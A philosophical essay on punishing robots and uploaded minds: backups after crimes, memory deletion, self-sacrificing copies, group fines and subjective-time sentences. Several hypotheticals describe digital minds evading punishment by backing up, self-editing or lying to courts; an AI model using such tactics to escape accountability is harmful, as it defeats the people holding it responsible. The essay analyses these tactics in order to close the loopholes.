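A commenter on Schwitzgebel's post feels strongly that Shriya-2 should go to prison anyway, because a rule that let her off would be "gameable". If Shriya doesn't mind whether she carries on as herself or as Shriya-2, she can commit whatever crimes she likes and then switch. Shriya lost a few months in the parachuting accident, but a careful criminal would lose much less. She could back herself up on Monday evening, rob the bank on Tuesday, destroy herself that night and carry on as her copy on Wednesday.

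Threatening to punish Shriya-2 would deter Shriya only if Shriya cared what happened to her copy. A commenter on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities makes this point about robots in general. He argues that punishment is meant to influence the robot while it is planning the crime, so punishing a copy it doesn't care about is useless. Shriya probably does care. People buy backups to carry on their lives, and Schwitzgebel suggests that having one may be why she was so willing to parachute. A robot whose employer backed it up against its wishes might not care about its copy.

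The reader who wants to punish Shriya-2 would let courts divide the punishment among the copies if there were many. He thinks this would deter someone who divided her concern in the same way, as long as the copies' total expected punishment exceeded the crime's expected benefit. This seems right only if she cares about each copy as much as she cares about herself. Suppose a court gives ten copies two years each. Someone who cares fully about all ten faces the equivalent of twenty years, but someone who gives each a tenth of her concern faces the equivalent of two. To deter the second person, the court would have to give every copy a sentence long enough to deter one person.

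If Shriya-2's defence is sound, punishing her to deter others is like jailing an innocent man to curb a crime wave. Negative retributivists forbid that. In a society where people routinely came back from backups, consequentialists couldn't dismiss the case as too rare to matter. They would have to accept punishing Shriya-2 or find a less harmful way to make the crime unprofitable.

One way would be to require frequent backups that their owners cannot delete. A Shriya restored from a backup made after the robbery would remember it and would be the robber's continuer, so the court could sentence her as it would sentence Lefty. Another of Schwitzgebel's readers, thinking of the science-fiction story *Altered Carbon*, asks when the police should be able to revive a dead suspect for trial. On Shriya-2's argument, the answer would depend on when the backup was made. If the police could find only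 the one from March, they would be bringing an innocent person to life to prosecute her.

### A plan made before the backup

Unlike Shriya, the robot who backs herself up on Monday in order to rob a bank on Tuesday already has the plan when she makes the backup. Pummer considers a similar case, Divide and Rob, in a footnote. A man who knows he is about to divide intends Lefty to rob a bank and Righty to write a cheque to a malaria charity. He divides, and both men do as he intended. Is Righty guilty of anything?

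Pummer thinks Righty might deserve punishment as the continuer of someone who formed a wicked intention, and also for failing to stop the robbery or warn anyone if he knew about it. But Pummer finds it implausible that what Righty deserves could depend on whether Lefty robs the bank. The robbery matters only as evidence of what the original man intended. Righty would be no less guilty if Lefty had lost his nerve outside the bank.

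Suppose Shriya had decided on the robbery in February. A duplicate running since March would be in Righty's position. She would remember the plan and could have called the police at any time before July. Shriya-2 could not have warned anyone, because she was not running until the robbery was over. So Schwitzgebel's claim that only a delay separates the two cases holds for the crime itself, but the delay can still affect guilt. Here it favours Shriya-2, who has only the inherited intention to answer for. If she wakes up in August still pleased with the plan, that is a fault of her own, but it can't have contributed to a robbery that had already happened.

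Intending to rob a bank is not usually a crime until the person takes real steps towards the robbery or agrees with somebody else to commit it. One of Schwitzgebel's readers mentions attempted murder and conspiracy as examples of how we already punish people for what their near-future selves would have done. If Shriya recruited a getaway driver in February, she was guilty of conspiracy before she made the backup. Shriya-2 is the continuer of that conspirator, so a retributivist can punish her for the conspiracy while acquitting her of the robbery.

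Making the backup could be a step in the plan, much like arranging a false alibi. This removes much of the worry about escaping punishment, since the people most likely to abuse backups are those who make them with a crime in mind. They would still get some advantage if courts punish planning more lightly than robbery. A judge who thought that unfair could ignore the difference and sentence Shriya-2 as if she had carried out the plan. But Shriya had from February to July to change her mind, and Shriya-2 can say that she herself might have done so in that time. Nobody can prove her wrong, although it counts against her that someone with the same mind went through with the robbery.

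The defence is strongest where the crime was unplanned and the accident was genuine. Shriya-2 would then have no guilty intention to answer for, only a character capable of robbery in July's circumstances. The Conscious Entities post shows where punishing people for their character would lead. It argues that if a robot's program settled what it would do, every copy of the program would deserve punishment, because only circumstances kept the others from committing the same crime. It adds that we might as well punish in advance. Most people would take this as a reason not to punish anyone for crimes they merely would have committed.

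Rehabilitation can still begin with the copy's character. A commenter on Schwitzgebel's post points out that a digital mind restored to an earlier state may keep making the mistake that led to its death. A robber who serves her sentence has had the chance to regret the robbery, but Shriya-2 has not. She may need help more than a repentant robber does, even if she deserves no punishment.

### Deleting the memory

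Suppose instead that Shriya does not go parachuting. After the robbery she deletes everything about it from her memory files and goes back to her knitting. She is the same robot in the same body, and nobody has copied her.

John Locke's theory of personal identity would make Shriya innocent. In *Of Identity and Diversity*, Locke founded "all the right and justice of reward and punishment" on personal identity, which he explained by consciousness of one's past thoughts and actions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity*, his examples show that someone can remain the same man without remaining the same person. If Socrates awake was not conscious of what Socrates asleep had thought, punishing him for it would be like punishing one twin for what the other did without his knowledge, because they looked alike. Locke accepted that human courts punish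 people for what they did while drunk and have since forgotten, because judges cannot tell real forgetting from pretence. A court might be able to inspect Shriya's memory and confirm that she does not remember the robbery, in which case that reason for punishing her would not apply.

On Parfit's view, an offender can deserve less punishment as his psychological connectedness to his earlier self weakens, and memory is only one part of that connectedness. In *Is Blameworthiness Forever?*, Khoury and Matheson develop this into a general account of how blame can fade. They accept that someone who was blameworthy on the day of the crime will always have been blameworthy on that day. But they deny that he must remain equally blameworthy forever, just as a fast swimmer need not stay fast for life.

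Khoury and Matheson ask us to imagine Leon, who at thirty is a ruthless conquistador and massacres the people of an island. He then drinks from a well that lets him live for centuries. His character changes as gradually as anyone's does, but by the age of 530 he is a moral saint and shares none of his earlier self's distinctive memories, desires or beliefs. He is still Leon on both leading accounts of identity, because he is the same living organism and is psychologically continuous with his earlier self, and neither account requires any particular trait to survive. So if identity were enough to preserve blame, Leon could be fully blameworthy at 530 whatever he was like by then. They find this hard to believe, because to blame someone is to attribute a flaw to them, and the old Leon doesn't have it.

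On this view, how blameworthy someone is now depends on how strongly they are connected to the person who acted. Blameworthiness need not fade steadily, and a sudden moral awakening could remove most of it at once. Leon might still have a duty to compensate his victims' descendants if he had benefited from the massacre, since people can owe compensation for wrongs they did not commit.

Shriya has changed much less than Leon. She has lost one memory but kept the greed and the contempt for other people's money that led her to rob the bank. Khoury and Matheson leave open which connections count. If they all count equally, deleting a memory barely reduces her guilt. If only those that led to the act count, as Khoury has suggested elsewhere, the deletion may not reduce her guilt at all. Locke's view would acquit her completely, even though she is still the kind of robot who commits robberies,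 and that seems a good reason to prefer Khoury and Matheson's view.

But she could also delete the greed. Khoury and Matheson consider the worry that their view makes it too easy to escape blame, for instance by doing a little charity work. They reply that what matters is the underlying psychology, which people can't change directly at will, so a person can't become blameless without changing deeply. That is true of humans, but a digital mind that could edit itself might change deeply in an afternoon, just because it wanted to avoid prison.

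The strongest reply is that an offender must not profit from forgetting. When Shriya deleted the memory, she still remembered the robbery and was fully guilty of it, and she deleted it to avoid punishment. If this worked, other digital criminals would do the same, and the law would punish only those who were too honest or too slow to edit themselves. Courts don't let defendants benefit from burning incriminating documents, and Shriya's memory was also evidence against her.

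The comparison is imperfect, because burning documents leaves the defendant guilty and only makes the guilt harder to prove. On Khoury and Matheson's view, a thorough edit would change what Shriya deserves, so a retributivist who agreed with them could not impose the full sentence afterwards. Charging her with tampering with her memory would not help either, since she could delete her memory of the tampering and whatever trait led her to do it. A retributivist who wants to keep the reply therefore has to reject the view that guilt fades, at least when the offender causes the fading. Those who punish to deter have an easier time, because they can announce in advance that deletion will never shorten a sentence. The announcement works because she hears it while she still has something to lose.

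Someone who deleted her greed but kept the memory of the robbery, and then turned herself in, would be a more sympathetic defendant. She would need no rehabilitation and could still apologise for what she did. On the censure view, the memory matters because it lets her recognise the crime as her own when the court condemns it.

The rule against profiting from forgetting also affects Shriya-2. Suppose Shriya survives the summer and deletes everything since March, leaving her mind identical to the backup. Khoury and Matheson count a connection only when the earlier state caused the later one. Shriya is therefore closely connected to the robber, because her old habits passed through the mind that robbed the bank, while Shriya-2 has no connection, because her habits came straight from the March file. Yet a technician could produce the same mind on the same hardware either by erasing the new data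 or by loading the old file over it, and it's hard to believe that guilt depends on which method he used.

The Conscious Entities post compares two robots. Crimbot 2 saves himself to an internal store every second and immediately loads himself again, while Crimbot 3 pauses for as long as that takes. They do the same things for the same reasons, so it would be absurd to call only Crimbot 3 guilty. Crimbot 2 loses nothing when he reloads, so the example shows only that saving and loading can't remove guilt. If Shriya-2 is innocent, it must be because the March file lacks something, and a Shriya who has deleted everything since March would lack it too.

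The two still differ in that one chose to forget and the other died in an accident. If a robber destroys herself so that her backup can take over, a court could reasonably treat her as it would a robber who deletes her memories. This would close the loophole, but it would hold a newly started Shriya-2 to a choice that she doesn't remember and, if her defence is right, did not make.

### Answering for somebody else

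Jeff Sebo's *Time Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility* offers a way to hold Shriya-2 partly responsible without deciding whether she is the robber. Sebo supposes, for the sake of argument, that a person becomes a new agent every few seconds, and that each new agent is responsible for the earlier ones' actions much as people can be responsible for each other's. He compares these successive agents to presidential administrations, which inherit their predecessors' policies and can't achieve much without continuing some of them.

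Sebo distinguishes several ways of being answerable for what someone else does. A member of a team of assassins is complicit in the killing even if she only planned it. Someone who hands over a gun is indirectly responsible if he should have foreseen the shooting. A person's character can also be open to criticism when someone just like her does wrong. Sebo imagines identical twins who both choose to drive drunk on the same night, and only one of them hits a child. The other did not kill anyone, but their family could fairly ask what the death reveals about her. Finally, people can be liable for things they had no part in. For example, someone who inherits a fortune made in the drug trade may have a duty to give it up.

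Shriya-2 would answer for the robbery in only some of these ways. If Shriya had planned it before March, Shriya-2 could be complicit as a planner. If not, Shriya-2 is open to criticism, like the luckier twin, and should return the money. She may also owe the bank an apology because she has chosen to take up Shriya's life and name, as a new president may owe one for a predecessor's war.

Sebo's cases of infidelity apply to the robot who deletes her memory. In one, a man has an affair while a side of him that comes out only at the bar is in charge. He is horrified afterwards, but he destroys the evidence and lies to his wife. Sebo thinks the man's normal self is complicit in the cover-up but not in the affair. In another, a man has an affair on a trip to Las Vegas, where he discovers a side of himself he had no reason to suspect, and he goes home and confesses. His normal self is open to some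 criticism and has to make amends, but is not to blame. A robot who deletes her memory of a robbery has covered it up, so the selves who arranged the deletion are to blame for the cover-up. Her later selves know nothing about it and are closer to the man who went to Las Vegas, although nobody has confessed in her case.

None of this clearly justifies sending Shriya-2 to prison. Sebo allows that we may sometimes harm the innocent as a by-product of punishing the guilty, as when a woman leaves a bad husband who is a good father, and her children suffer as a result. That could justify imprisoning an ordinary robber whose better self did not want to rob anyone, because prison would also punish his worse self. But the Shriya who robbed the bank died in the parachuting accident, so if Shriya-2 is innocent, imprisoning her would not punish anyone guilty.

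## A copy that accepts punishment for the sake of its group

A digital mind might accept punishment instead of trying to escape it by restoring a backup or deleting a memory. Suppose a thousand instances of one upload run a campaign to save a forest. One of them breaks into a timber company's accounts and moves the money to the campaign fund. It expects to be the only instance the police catch, and it expects a court to delete it. It goes ahead because the other 999 will continue the campaign.

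The court knows whom to punish, because the instance planned the theft, remembers it and admits it. A retributivist could say that it deserved to be deleted, at least if theft can ever deserve that. But the threat of deletion didn't prevent this theft, and deleting the instance doesn't prevent another, because any of the other 999 copies could steal next week.

In their propositions about digital minds, Bostrom and Shulman write that minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a collective goal would challenge any legal system that relies on individuals fearing personal punishment. They suggest that the law might have to aim its sanctions at the group's goals instead, or at the minds' creators.

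### When a threat deters

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an article that first appeared in 1968, assumed that someone commits a crime if he expects more from it than from anything else he could do with his time and resources. On this view, criminals don't have unusual motives, only different costs and benefits. Leaving aside attitudes to risk, which Becker's theory allows for, a threat deters a crime when

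probability of detection × penalty > gain from the crime.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the theft is worth 100 to whoever gets the money and the police solve half of such thefts. An instance that cared only about itself would lose everything, say 1,000, if a court deleted it. Its expected loss would be 500, so it would not steal. The group can start another instance from a backup, so it loses only what the thief had learned since that backup was made. If that knowledge is worth 10 to the group, the expected loss is 5, and an instance that cares only about the group will steal.

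| Threat | Loss if detected | Expected loss | Gain | Does it deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion of an instance that cares only about itself | 1,000 | 500 | 100 | Yes |
| Deletion of an instance that cares only about its group | 10 | 5 | 100 | No |
| Fine of 150 on the group | 150 | 75 | 100 | No |
| Fine of 250 on the group | 250 | 125 | 100 | Yes |

A fine on the group has to exceed 200 to deter the theft, because the group expects to pay it only half the time. If the court also deletes the thief, a fine above 190 is enough.

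Becker says people with judicial experience commonly believe that raising the chance of conviction reduces crime more than raising the punishment does. In this example, raising the chance that a court will delete the thief doesn't deter the group, because even if the police caught every thief, the group would give up 10 to get 100. Better detection helps only if the court can fine the group, but then it helps a lot. If the police always caught the thief, any fine above 100 would deter the group.

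### Why an instance might accept deletion

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, uses "superorganism" for a group of related uploads who are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Some might be ready to do so because they think deletion takes away nothing important. If a technician deletes an upload and starts a copy saved the night before, the upload might regard this as no worse than waking up with no memory of a night's drinking. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an exact copy, while slightly fewer thought that she dies. He points out that the survey asked only about a person's own successors. The thief is leaving its work to instances that branched off earlier, so it needs an even broader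 view of survival.

Other uploads might think that deletion kills them and accept it anyway. Shulman compares them to a soldier who would die for her country and might be willing to do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects.

These two kinds of thief would respond differently to prison. An instance that thinks of deletion as forgetting may still dread twenty years in a cell, because it would live through them. A court could deter that instance by threatening prison instead of deletion, unless the instance could delete itself when the police arrived. The soldier would accept prison as well as deletion if that served the cause.

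Shulman expects economic competition to favour such groups. A superorganism could save an upload at its most alert, start a copy from that state for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. He thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. Uploads who minded deletion would instead try to escape. If wages fell to the bare cost of running an upload, even a modest productivity advantage could let superorganisms outbid everyone else for hardware and come to make up most of the population. Deletion would then not deter most offenders.

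The economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a similar economy of uploads, whom he calls ems. Most of them are temporary copies that end after a short task. Ems think of such a copy as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember, and they don't see its end as death.

Threatening to delete more instances would not help much. In the example, the court would have to threaten more than twenty deletions to make the theft unprofitable. Shulman imagines a war in which a surprise attack would destroy the enemy completely and retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. This would be a disaster for ordinary people, but a superorganism could use the spoils to build new hardware and replace its dead, so the losses would be no worse for it than everyday deletion. The same reasoning suggests that a court should threaten something the group can't easily replace, such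 as its money or its computers.

### Sanctions on the whole group

A fine on the campaign fund might work better against the thief than a fine on a company works against a dishonest employee. The employee may not care whether the shareholders pay, as long as he keeps his bonus. The thief cares only about the forest, so it counts every pound the campaign loses as its own loss. The more loyal it is to the group, the more a group sanction will influence it.

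The court could also threaten the goal itself by announcing that the state will open part of the forest to loggers after every theft. This would probably deter the campaign, but it would also punish everyone else who loves the forest. If a group's goal were to ruin a rival, blocking that goal would harm nobody else, so this sanction suits malicious goals better than admirable ones.

A group may also have too little to lose. If the campaign has only 40 in the bank, a fine of 250 deters no more than a fine of 40. Bostrom and Shulman add that a group of selfless agents with the same goal could spread across many countries, which would protect it from action by any single state. A legal system could require groups to deposit money before they start operating. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) proposes something similar for AI agents, a registered fund or insurance policy based on the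 Roman *peculium*, a fund whose value capped the owner's liability. In the forest example, a cap below 200 would leave theft profitable.

### Copies that share responsibility

A fine on the group also falls on instances that stole nothing, but Bostrom and Shulman give one reason this might be fair. The law already holds people responsible for what they did decades ago, and two copies may be more closely related than a person is to their distant past self. They suggest that related instances may therefore have collective rights and responsibilities, for example over shared intellectual property or reputation.

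This seems right about property and less convincing about guilt. An old man developed from his younger self, whereas the other 999 instances are related to the thief only as Righty is to Lefty. But if all the instances own the campaign fund together, they can reasonably share its debts. In ancient societies that held a whole clan liable for one member's wrongs, the clan often owned property collectively too. Hanson predicts that clans of ems, each made up of all the copies of one original human, would similarly become units of both finance and liability. He expects ems to trust their clans more than we trust our families.

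Marion Smiley argues in *From Moral Agency to Collective Wrongs* that collective responsibility belongs to a group as a whole, and that we can't treat it as individual responsibility shared by the members. On her view, a court could hold the campaign responsible for the theft without concluding that each instance is a thief. That might justify fining the fund, but not deleting all thousand instances.

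Group sanctions also give members an incentive to police each other. Dillbary and Miceli (2023), in *Of Sinners & Scapegoats*, report that the few articles on collective liability praise it for encouraging members to watch each other before a crime and for drawing out information about the culprit afterwards. In the forest case, the police already have the culprit, so only the first effect could justify the fine.

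Copies might be very good at watching each other. Bostrom and Shulman point out that some goals, such as wanting a forest to survive, don't refer to the mind that has them. Copying a mind with such goals produces a population with identical motives, so observing some members helps to predict the others. An instance that noticed itself planning a theft would have good reason to think others were too.

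Whether a copy would try to stop another copy's theft depends on what it wants. A copy that shares the thief's goal will help the thief unless the fine makes theft bad for the forest, in which case the thief would not want to steal either. Policing therefore adds little among copies with the same goal, but it does more among selfish copies that share a bank account, because each would lose money from another's crime and could avoid the loss by reporting it. Copies that have drifted away from the campaign may also be willing to report a theft, but they will find it harder to predict one.

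The instances may also have profited, and if the stolen money is in the campaign fund, all of them have to give it back, even those who knew nothing. But if the police solve only half of all thefts, returning the 100 doesn't deter anyone, because the group still gains 50 on average. To deter the theft, the court has to take more than 100 on top, and the instances' profit doesn't justify taking that extra money. If the police solved nine thefts in ten, the court would need to take only about 11 extra, and if they solved one in ten, it would need to take 900. Catching more thieves is therefore one of the best ways to protect innocent copies from heavy group fines.

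Digital minds may make this easier. Hanson suggests that a police copy could search someone's private data and then end, revealing only whether it had found a crime. Bostrom and Shulman describe a similar inspector that would discard its memories after reporting. Like the thief, Hanson's police copy would accept its own end for the sake of a group.

### Copies that had no part in the crime

Suppose a hundred of the thousand instances left the campaign years ago. Some of them now teach mathematics, and a few have joined the timber company. They didn't want the theft, didn't profit from it and couldn't have prevented it, so a fine on the whole copy group would punish them only for sharing an origin with the thief.

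In Shulman's superorganisms, few copies would come to disagree with their group, because members would agree to be deleted after a limited time, before their experiences could change their values. Hanson doubts that large groups could stay so uniform. In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, he argues that copies with different jobs would adapt to them, and that there may be no easy way to merge their skills back into one mind. If a group kept restarting from a single all-round copy, its workers would be worse at each job than specialists. Finding and removing differences in values might also take a lot of resources. Hanson notes that organisms and organisations tend to share values on small scales and much less on large ones. So a team of ten copies might be as loyal as Shulman imagines, while a clan of a million would include many copies with very different values.

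Hanson also thinks that ems could get most of the benefits of cooperation from property rights, contracts and trade, without sharing values to this degree. If he is right, many copies would still care about themselves, and ordinary punishment would deter them.

This remains true even if selfish copies plan for one of them to take the blame. Bostrom and Shulman note that treaty bots, AIs that enforce agreements, could produce organisations whose members would sacrifice themselves. Suppose ten selfish copies agree to draw lots, and a treaty bot ensures that the loser commits the theft. Using the same invented numbers, each copy would gain 10 from a tenth of the money, but would lose 50 on average from a one-in-ten chance of being the thief, whose expected loss is 500, so none of them should sign. If they signed anyway, all ten would be guilty of conspiracy, and the court could punish each of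 them without holding an innocent copy responsible.

In "Rules", the chapter on law in *The Age of Em*, Hanson suggests a way to tell loyal copies from dissenters. Courts could use copies archived just before an event to infer what those minds knew and intended. A court could start the thief's last backup and ask it who else knew of the plan. The backup might lie out of loyalty, though Hanson thinks that even shallow mind-reading would help to expose lies. The court would also be starting a conscious being only to interrogate it.

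Without such evidence, a court might look at the kind of crime. In *Forks, Duplicates, and Justice* (2001), a mailing-list exchange with Hanson, Lee Corbin proposes that if a crime came from a "lower level" impulse, courts should punish only the duplicate that committed it. If it came directly from beliefs or ideology, they should consider punishing all the close duplicates. This makes some sense for deterrence, because a threat to the group may be more likely to influence a plan that serves a shared ideology than a fit of temper. But a copy can share the thief's love of the forest and still refuse to steal for it, and Corbin's test might punish that copy for its beliefs. A negative retributivist would reject this and let the state take only the copy's share of the stolen money.

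Dillbary and Miceli warn that enforcers often discount or ignore the cost to innocent members of a group, even when they sincerely want to deter crime. Many others impose collective sanctions out of self-interest or bigotry. This danger could be serious for digital minds, because human judges may see them as interchangeable. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) similarly objects that, for current AI, punishing a whole model would be disproportionate for its "innocent" instances.

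Fines can also do more harm to copies than to humans. Hanson expects competition to push most ems' wages to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting their hardware. A group that close to subsistence might be able to pay a large fine only by shutting some members down. The loyal majority would choose whom to shut down, and it might well choose the dissenters. A court could prevent this by fining the campaign fund and the instances that control it, but not the maths teachers. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes corporations for AIs, partly because they would give AIs a reason to share control only with others that have the same goals. Members of such a corporation would have chosen to share its risks, a choice that a copy does not make merely by being created.

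### Punishing whoever made the copies

Bostrom and Shulman would also target the creator. If a company made the thousand instances and hired them out to the campaign, it probably cares about money, so Becker's rule applies to it as usual. The company can also find out what its products are willing to do. Shulman suggests that creators could test copies exhaustively, put them in staged situations and observe their software directly.

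A smaller fine can deter the company than the group, because the company's fine only has to outweigh the cost of being careful, while the group's has to outweigh the gain from the theft. Suppose proper testing would have cost the company 20 and prevented the theft. If the police solve half of such thefts, any fine above 40 makes testing worthwhile, whereas deterring the group takes a fine of more than 200. Fining the company also doesn't take money from innocent copies.

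Bostrom and Shulman hold that designing AIs to have specific motivations is not generally wrong, though some ways of doing it may be. Willingness to die for others is not a crime, and a fire service might want copies who have it. The company would be at fault for making minds willing to steal for a cause, or for failing to check for this when it could have.

In the 2001 exchange, Hanson proposes a limit based on deterrence. He thinks the other duplicates clearly should not be punished if the copying happened so long ago that the original could not conceivably have anticipated the crime and acted to prevent it. If the original could have prevented it, he considers the question more open, and thinks the case for punishing a duplicate is stronger if it is easier to find and punish than the culprit. The limit seems right for creators too, since a threat can influence only what they could have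 foreseen. But being easy to find is a reason to sue someone for compensation and shouldn't count as evidence of guilt.

Sometimes the creator is the original mind, and Shulman explains why even a self-interested upload might make copies that would sacrifice themselves for each other. If an upload A is about to become B and C and cares equally about both, A will usually do best if B and C care equally about one another, so A has reason to train them to do so. Threatening A before the copying could deter it, because A still has selfish interests. If A already cared only about the forest, the law would again have to threaten the campaign's money.

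## A four-year sentence for a mind that runs a thousand times faster

Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask how a court should count a four-year prison sentence for an upload who runs much faster than a human brain. If it counts calendar years, the upload might experience thousands of years in prison. If it counts the years he experiences, he might be free within a couple of days.

Subjective time is wall-clock time multiplied by speed, so for an upload who runs a thousand times faster than a human:

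- Four wall-clock years contain 4 × 1,000 = 4,000 subjective years.
- Four subjective years take 4 ÷ 1,000 = 0.004 wall-clock years, or about 35 hours.

An upload running a thousand times faster than a human who began a sentence of four subjective years at nine on Monday morning would go free at eight on Tuesday evening. If the sentence were four wall-clock years instead, the upload would serve four thousand subjective years, which is longer than the time since Hammurabi issued his laws. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think that someone could build a brain that computes a million times as fast as ours. For that mind, four wall-clock years would contain four million subjective years, and four subjective years would take about two minutes.

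They formulate a Principle of Subjective Rate of Time but don't argue for it. The principle is that subjective duration counts when the duration of an experience is "of basic normative significance", meaning that it matters in itself and not only because of its effects. The length of a sentence may matter because of what the prisoner goes through, but it may also matter because it stops him from taking other people's money, and the principle doesn't cover that. Whether to measure his sentence in subjective or objective time may therefore depend on why the state is punishing him.

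### The clock for each purpose

Suppose the upload robbed a bank, and a human who committed the same robbery would get four years. A retributivist who thinks that robbers deserve to suffer should count subjective time. Kolber (2009), in *The Subjective Experience of Punishment*, describes a community that punishes people with electric shocks. A given voltage hurts someone who weighs 100 pounds far more than someone who weighs 300, so the community has to use different voltages to punish both equally for the same crime. Calendar years, like volts, are a good measure of suffering only if the same amount affects everyone equally, and a fast upload experiences far more in a year than a human does. In four calendar years he would experience a thousand times as much prison as the human robber, which even a negative retributivist should forbid.

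He might not suffer a thousand times as much. Kolber notes that prisoners in long confinement may gradually return to their usual mood, so the three-thousandth year could be easier than the first. But nobody has been imprisoned that long, and a humanlike mind might go mad instead of getting used to it. The sentence could also outlast the robber's guilt, if Khoury and Matheson are right that guilt fades as a person changes. In their example, the conquistador Leon becomes a saint over five hundred years. The upload would experience five hundred years in his first six months in prison, and would still have three and a half years to serve.

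Reform also depends mostly on subjective time, because prisoners learn trades and reflect on their crimes at the speed at which they think. A course that takes a human six months would take the upload less than four and a half hours, provided his teachers ran as fast as he did. But an hour with a human therapist would last six weeks for him, and he would spend nearly all of it waiting for her to finish her sentences. Some parts of reform depend on events outside. If he injured a bank clerk, she might still be in hospital when his sentence ended after 35 hours, and he would have served it without finding out how badly he had hurt her.

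Someone who imprisons the robber to protect the public should count wall-clock time, at least if the public is human. Thirty-five hours in prison protects human bank clerks from him for only a day and a half, even though he experiences it as four years. If his potential victims were uploads running as fast as he does, they would also experience those 35 hours as four years of safety.

Speed can still affect how long the public needs protection. Many humans give up crime as they grow older. If the upload lost interest in robbery after ten subjective years, that would take less than four days, and the state would no longer need to hold him to protect the public. Speed can also make him more dangerous while he is free. A bank robber with a robot body can move only as fast as the body, but an upload who commits fraud by email could write to a thousand times as many victims a day as a human.

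Deterrence depends on how the upload imagines the sentence before he commits the crime. Kolber notes, in a blog post also called *The Subjective Experience of Punishment*, that the best level of punishment for deterring people who greatly fear prison differs from the best level for people who don't. Fast minds could also differ in whether they discount the future by subjective or wall-clock time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an upload gives each subjective year 5% less weight than the one before. Four subjective years then weigh about as much as 3.7 undiscounted years, and 4,000 subjective years weigh as much as 20, because he hardly cares about anything after the first century. A sentence a thousand times longer is therefore only about five times as threatening. If he discounted at the same rate by wall-clock years instead, the 4,000 subjective years would weigh as much as 3,700,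 and the longer sentence would be nearly a thousand times as threatening.

Slow policing would also make an upload who discounted by subjective years very hard to deter. If the police took six months to arrest him, his sentence would begin 500 subjective years after the crime. When he planned the robbery, that sentence would have less than a billionth of the weight of one that began at once, and no increase in its length could make up for the delay. A government that wanted to deter minds like his would do better to employ police officers who run as fast as the criminals.

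If the purpose is censure, the sentence has to make sense to the people who hear about it. If a newspaper reported that a robber went free after 35 hours, most human readers would think the court hadn't taken the robbery seriously. They would understand a sentence of four calendar years, but they might not realise that the robber would experience it as 4,000. In a society with many fast minds, people could learn to read sentences in subjective years, as travellers learn to read prices in a foreign currency. Until then, a court could announce both the calendar and the subjective length.

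The offender has to understand the sentence too. Kolber argues that disapproval doesn't punish anyone who is unaware of it, and that some people react much more strongly to shame than others. The upload could finish his sentence in 35 hours, before most of his human neighbours had heard about the robbery and begun to disapprove.

Von Hirsch, who judges severity by a penalty's typical effect on people's lives, might also accept measuring a sentence in subjective time. Kolber quotes him as allowing exceptions where illness or old age gives a penalty "an uncharacteristic bite". Running a thousand times faster than the typical prisoner seems a much better reason for an exception than either.

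### Missing other people's lives

A human who spends four years in prison also misses four years of other people's lives. His children start school or leave home, his friends marry, and his mother may die. If an upload with a human family served four subjective years, he would go through as much in prison as the human robber but miss only a day and a half of the lives of his family and friends.

If the upload's family and friends ran as fast as he did, they would live four years without him during those 35 hours, as a human prisoner's would during a four-year sentence. Four wall-clock years in prison would be far worse for him, because his family would live 4,000 years without him. So a sentence measured in subjective years closely matches a human sentence if the offender lives among minds of his own speed, but not if he lives among humans.

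Kolber's way of measuring severity accounts for this by comparing the offender's life under punishment with the life he would otherwise have had, so the same prison term is more severe for someone with more to lose. The court would have to ask how much the upload would have seen of his human family in those 35 hours if he had been free. He might have slowed down to have dinner with them on Monday evening, in which case that dinner is the only time with them he would lose.

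A court might try to make up the difference by releasing him after 35 hours but forbidding him to contact his family for four calendar years. This would go much too far, because at his usual speed he would live through 4,000 years without them. Any loss the court imposes for a set period of calendar time lasts a thousand times longer in his experience.

Another argument for wall-clock time is based on the proportion of a life that a sentence takes up. A human with fifty years left loses 8% of them to a four-year sentence. An upload with fifty wall-clock years left has 50,000 subjective years, so four subjective years are only 0.008% of them. To take 8%, the court would have to imprison him for four wall-clock years.

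But courts don't give humans longer sentences for having more years left to live. Few people think that a robber of 25 should serve longer than a robber of 65 because he usually has more years left. Kolber reports that the American federal sentencing guidelines told judges that age was not ordinarily relevant to whether they should depart from the recommended sentence. It is hard to see why courts should treat uploads differently.

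### Whether a sentence is as severe as it feels

The case for subjective time has so far assumed that a punishment is more severe if the prisoner experiences more of it. That assumption is controversial even for humans. Kolber defends it by imagining two offenders, Sensitive and Insensitive, who commit the same crime and each spend four years in identical prisons. Sensitive lives in constant fear and distress, while Insensitive finds prison merely unpleasant. Kolber argues that Sensitive's punishment is more severe.

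His main reason is that nobody should knowingly cause serious distress without a justification, and a theory of punishment that ignores how prisoners feel can't justify the distress that punishment causes. He imagines a warden who adds something to the prison's water that makes the inmates more anxious. We would condemn the warden even if he left their cells, meals and sentences unchanged. In another version, the contamination is accidental, but the warden knows about it and doesn't bother to close the valve that would stop it. This warden resembles an official who knows that the upload will live through 4,000 years in his cell and could prevent it by changing a computer setting, but does nothing.

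Some retributivists would answer that prison punishes people by taking away their liberty, which Sensitive and Insensitive lose equally. Kolber replies that liberty matters to punishment because of how people experience losing it. Banning someone who hates opera from listening to it takes away a liberty but doesn't punish him. If a man happens to stay at home all week and never learns that a guard was outside to keep him in, retributivists shouldn't count that as a week of home confinement. A small cell is usually worse than a large one, but only because people like to have space.

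Kolber thinks the state may have good practical reasons to give Sensitive the same four years as the other offender, as long as it doesn't pretend that it has punished them equally. Measuring distress is expensive, prisoners could exaggerate it, and rich offenders who are used to comfort might benefit most from adjusted sentences.

Several legal scholars disagree. Simons (2009) replied directly to Kolber in *Retributivists Need Not and Should Not Endorse the Subjectivist Account of Punishment*. Markel and Flanders (2010), in *Bentham on Stilts*, accept that people experience the same punishment differently, but deny that this is "critically relevant" to how a liberal democracy should design or justify retributive punishment. Gray (2010), in *Punishment as Suffering*, answers the complaint that offenders suffer to different degrees under the same sentence and start from different levels of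 happiness. Gray calls the two sides subjectivists, who measure punishment by the offender's experience, and objectivists, who look to acts, culpability and desert.

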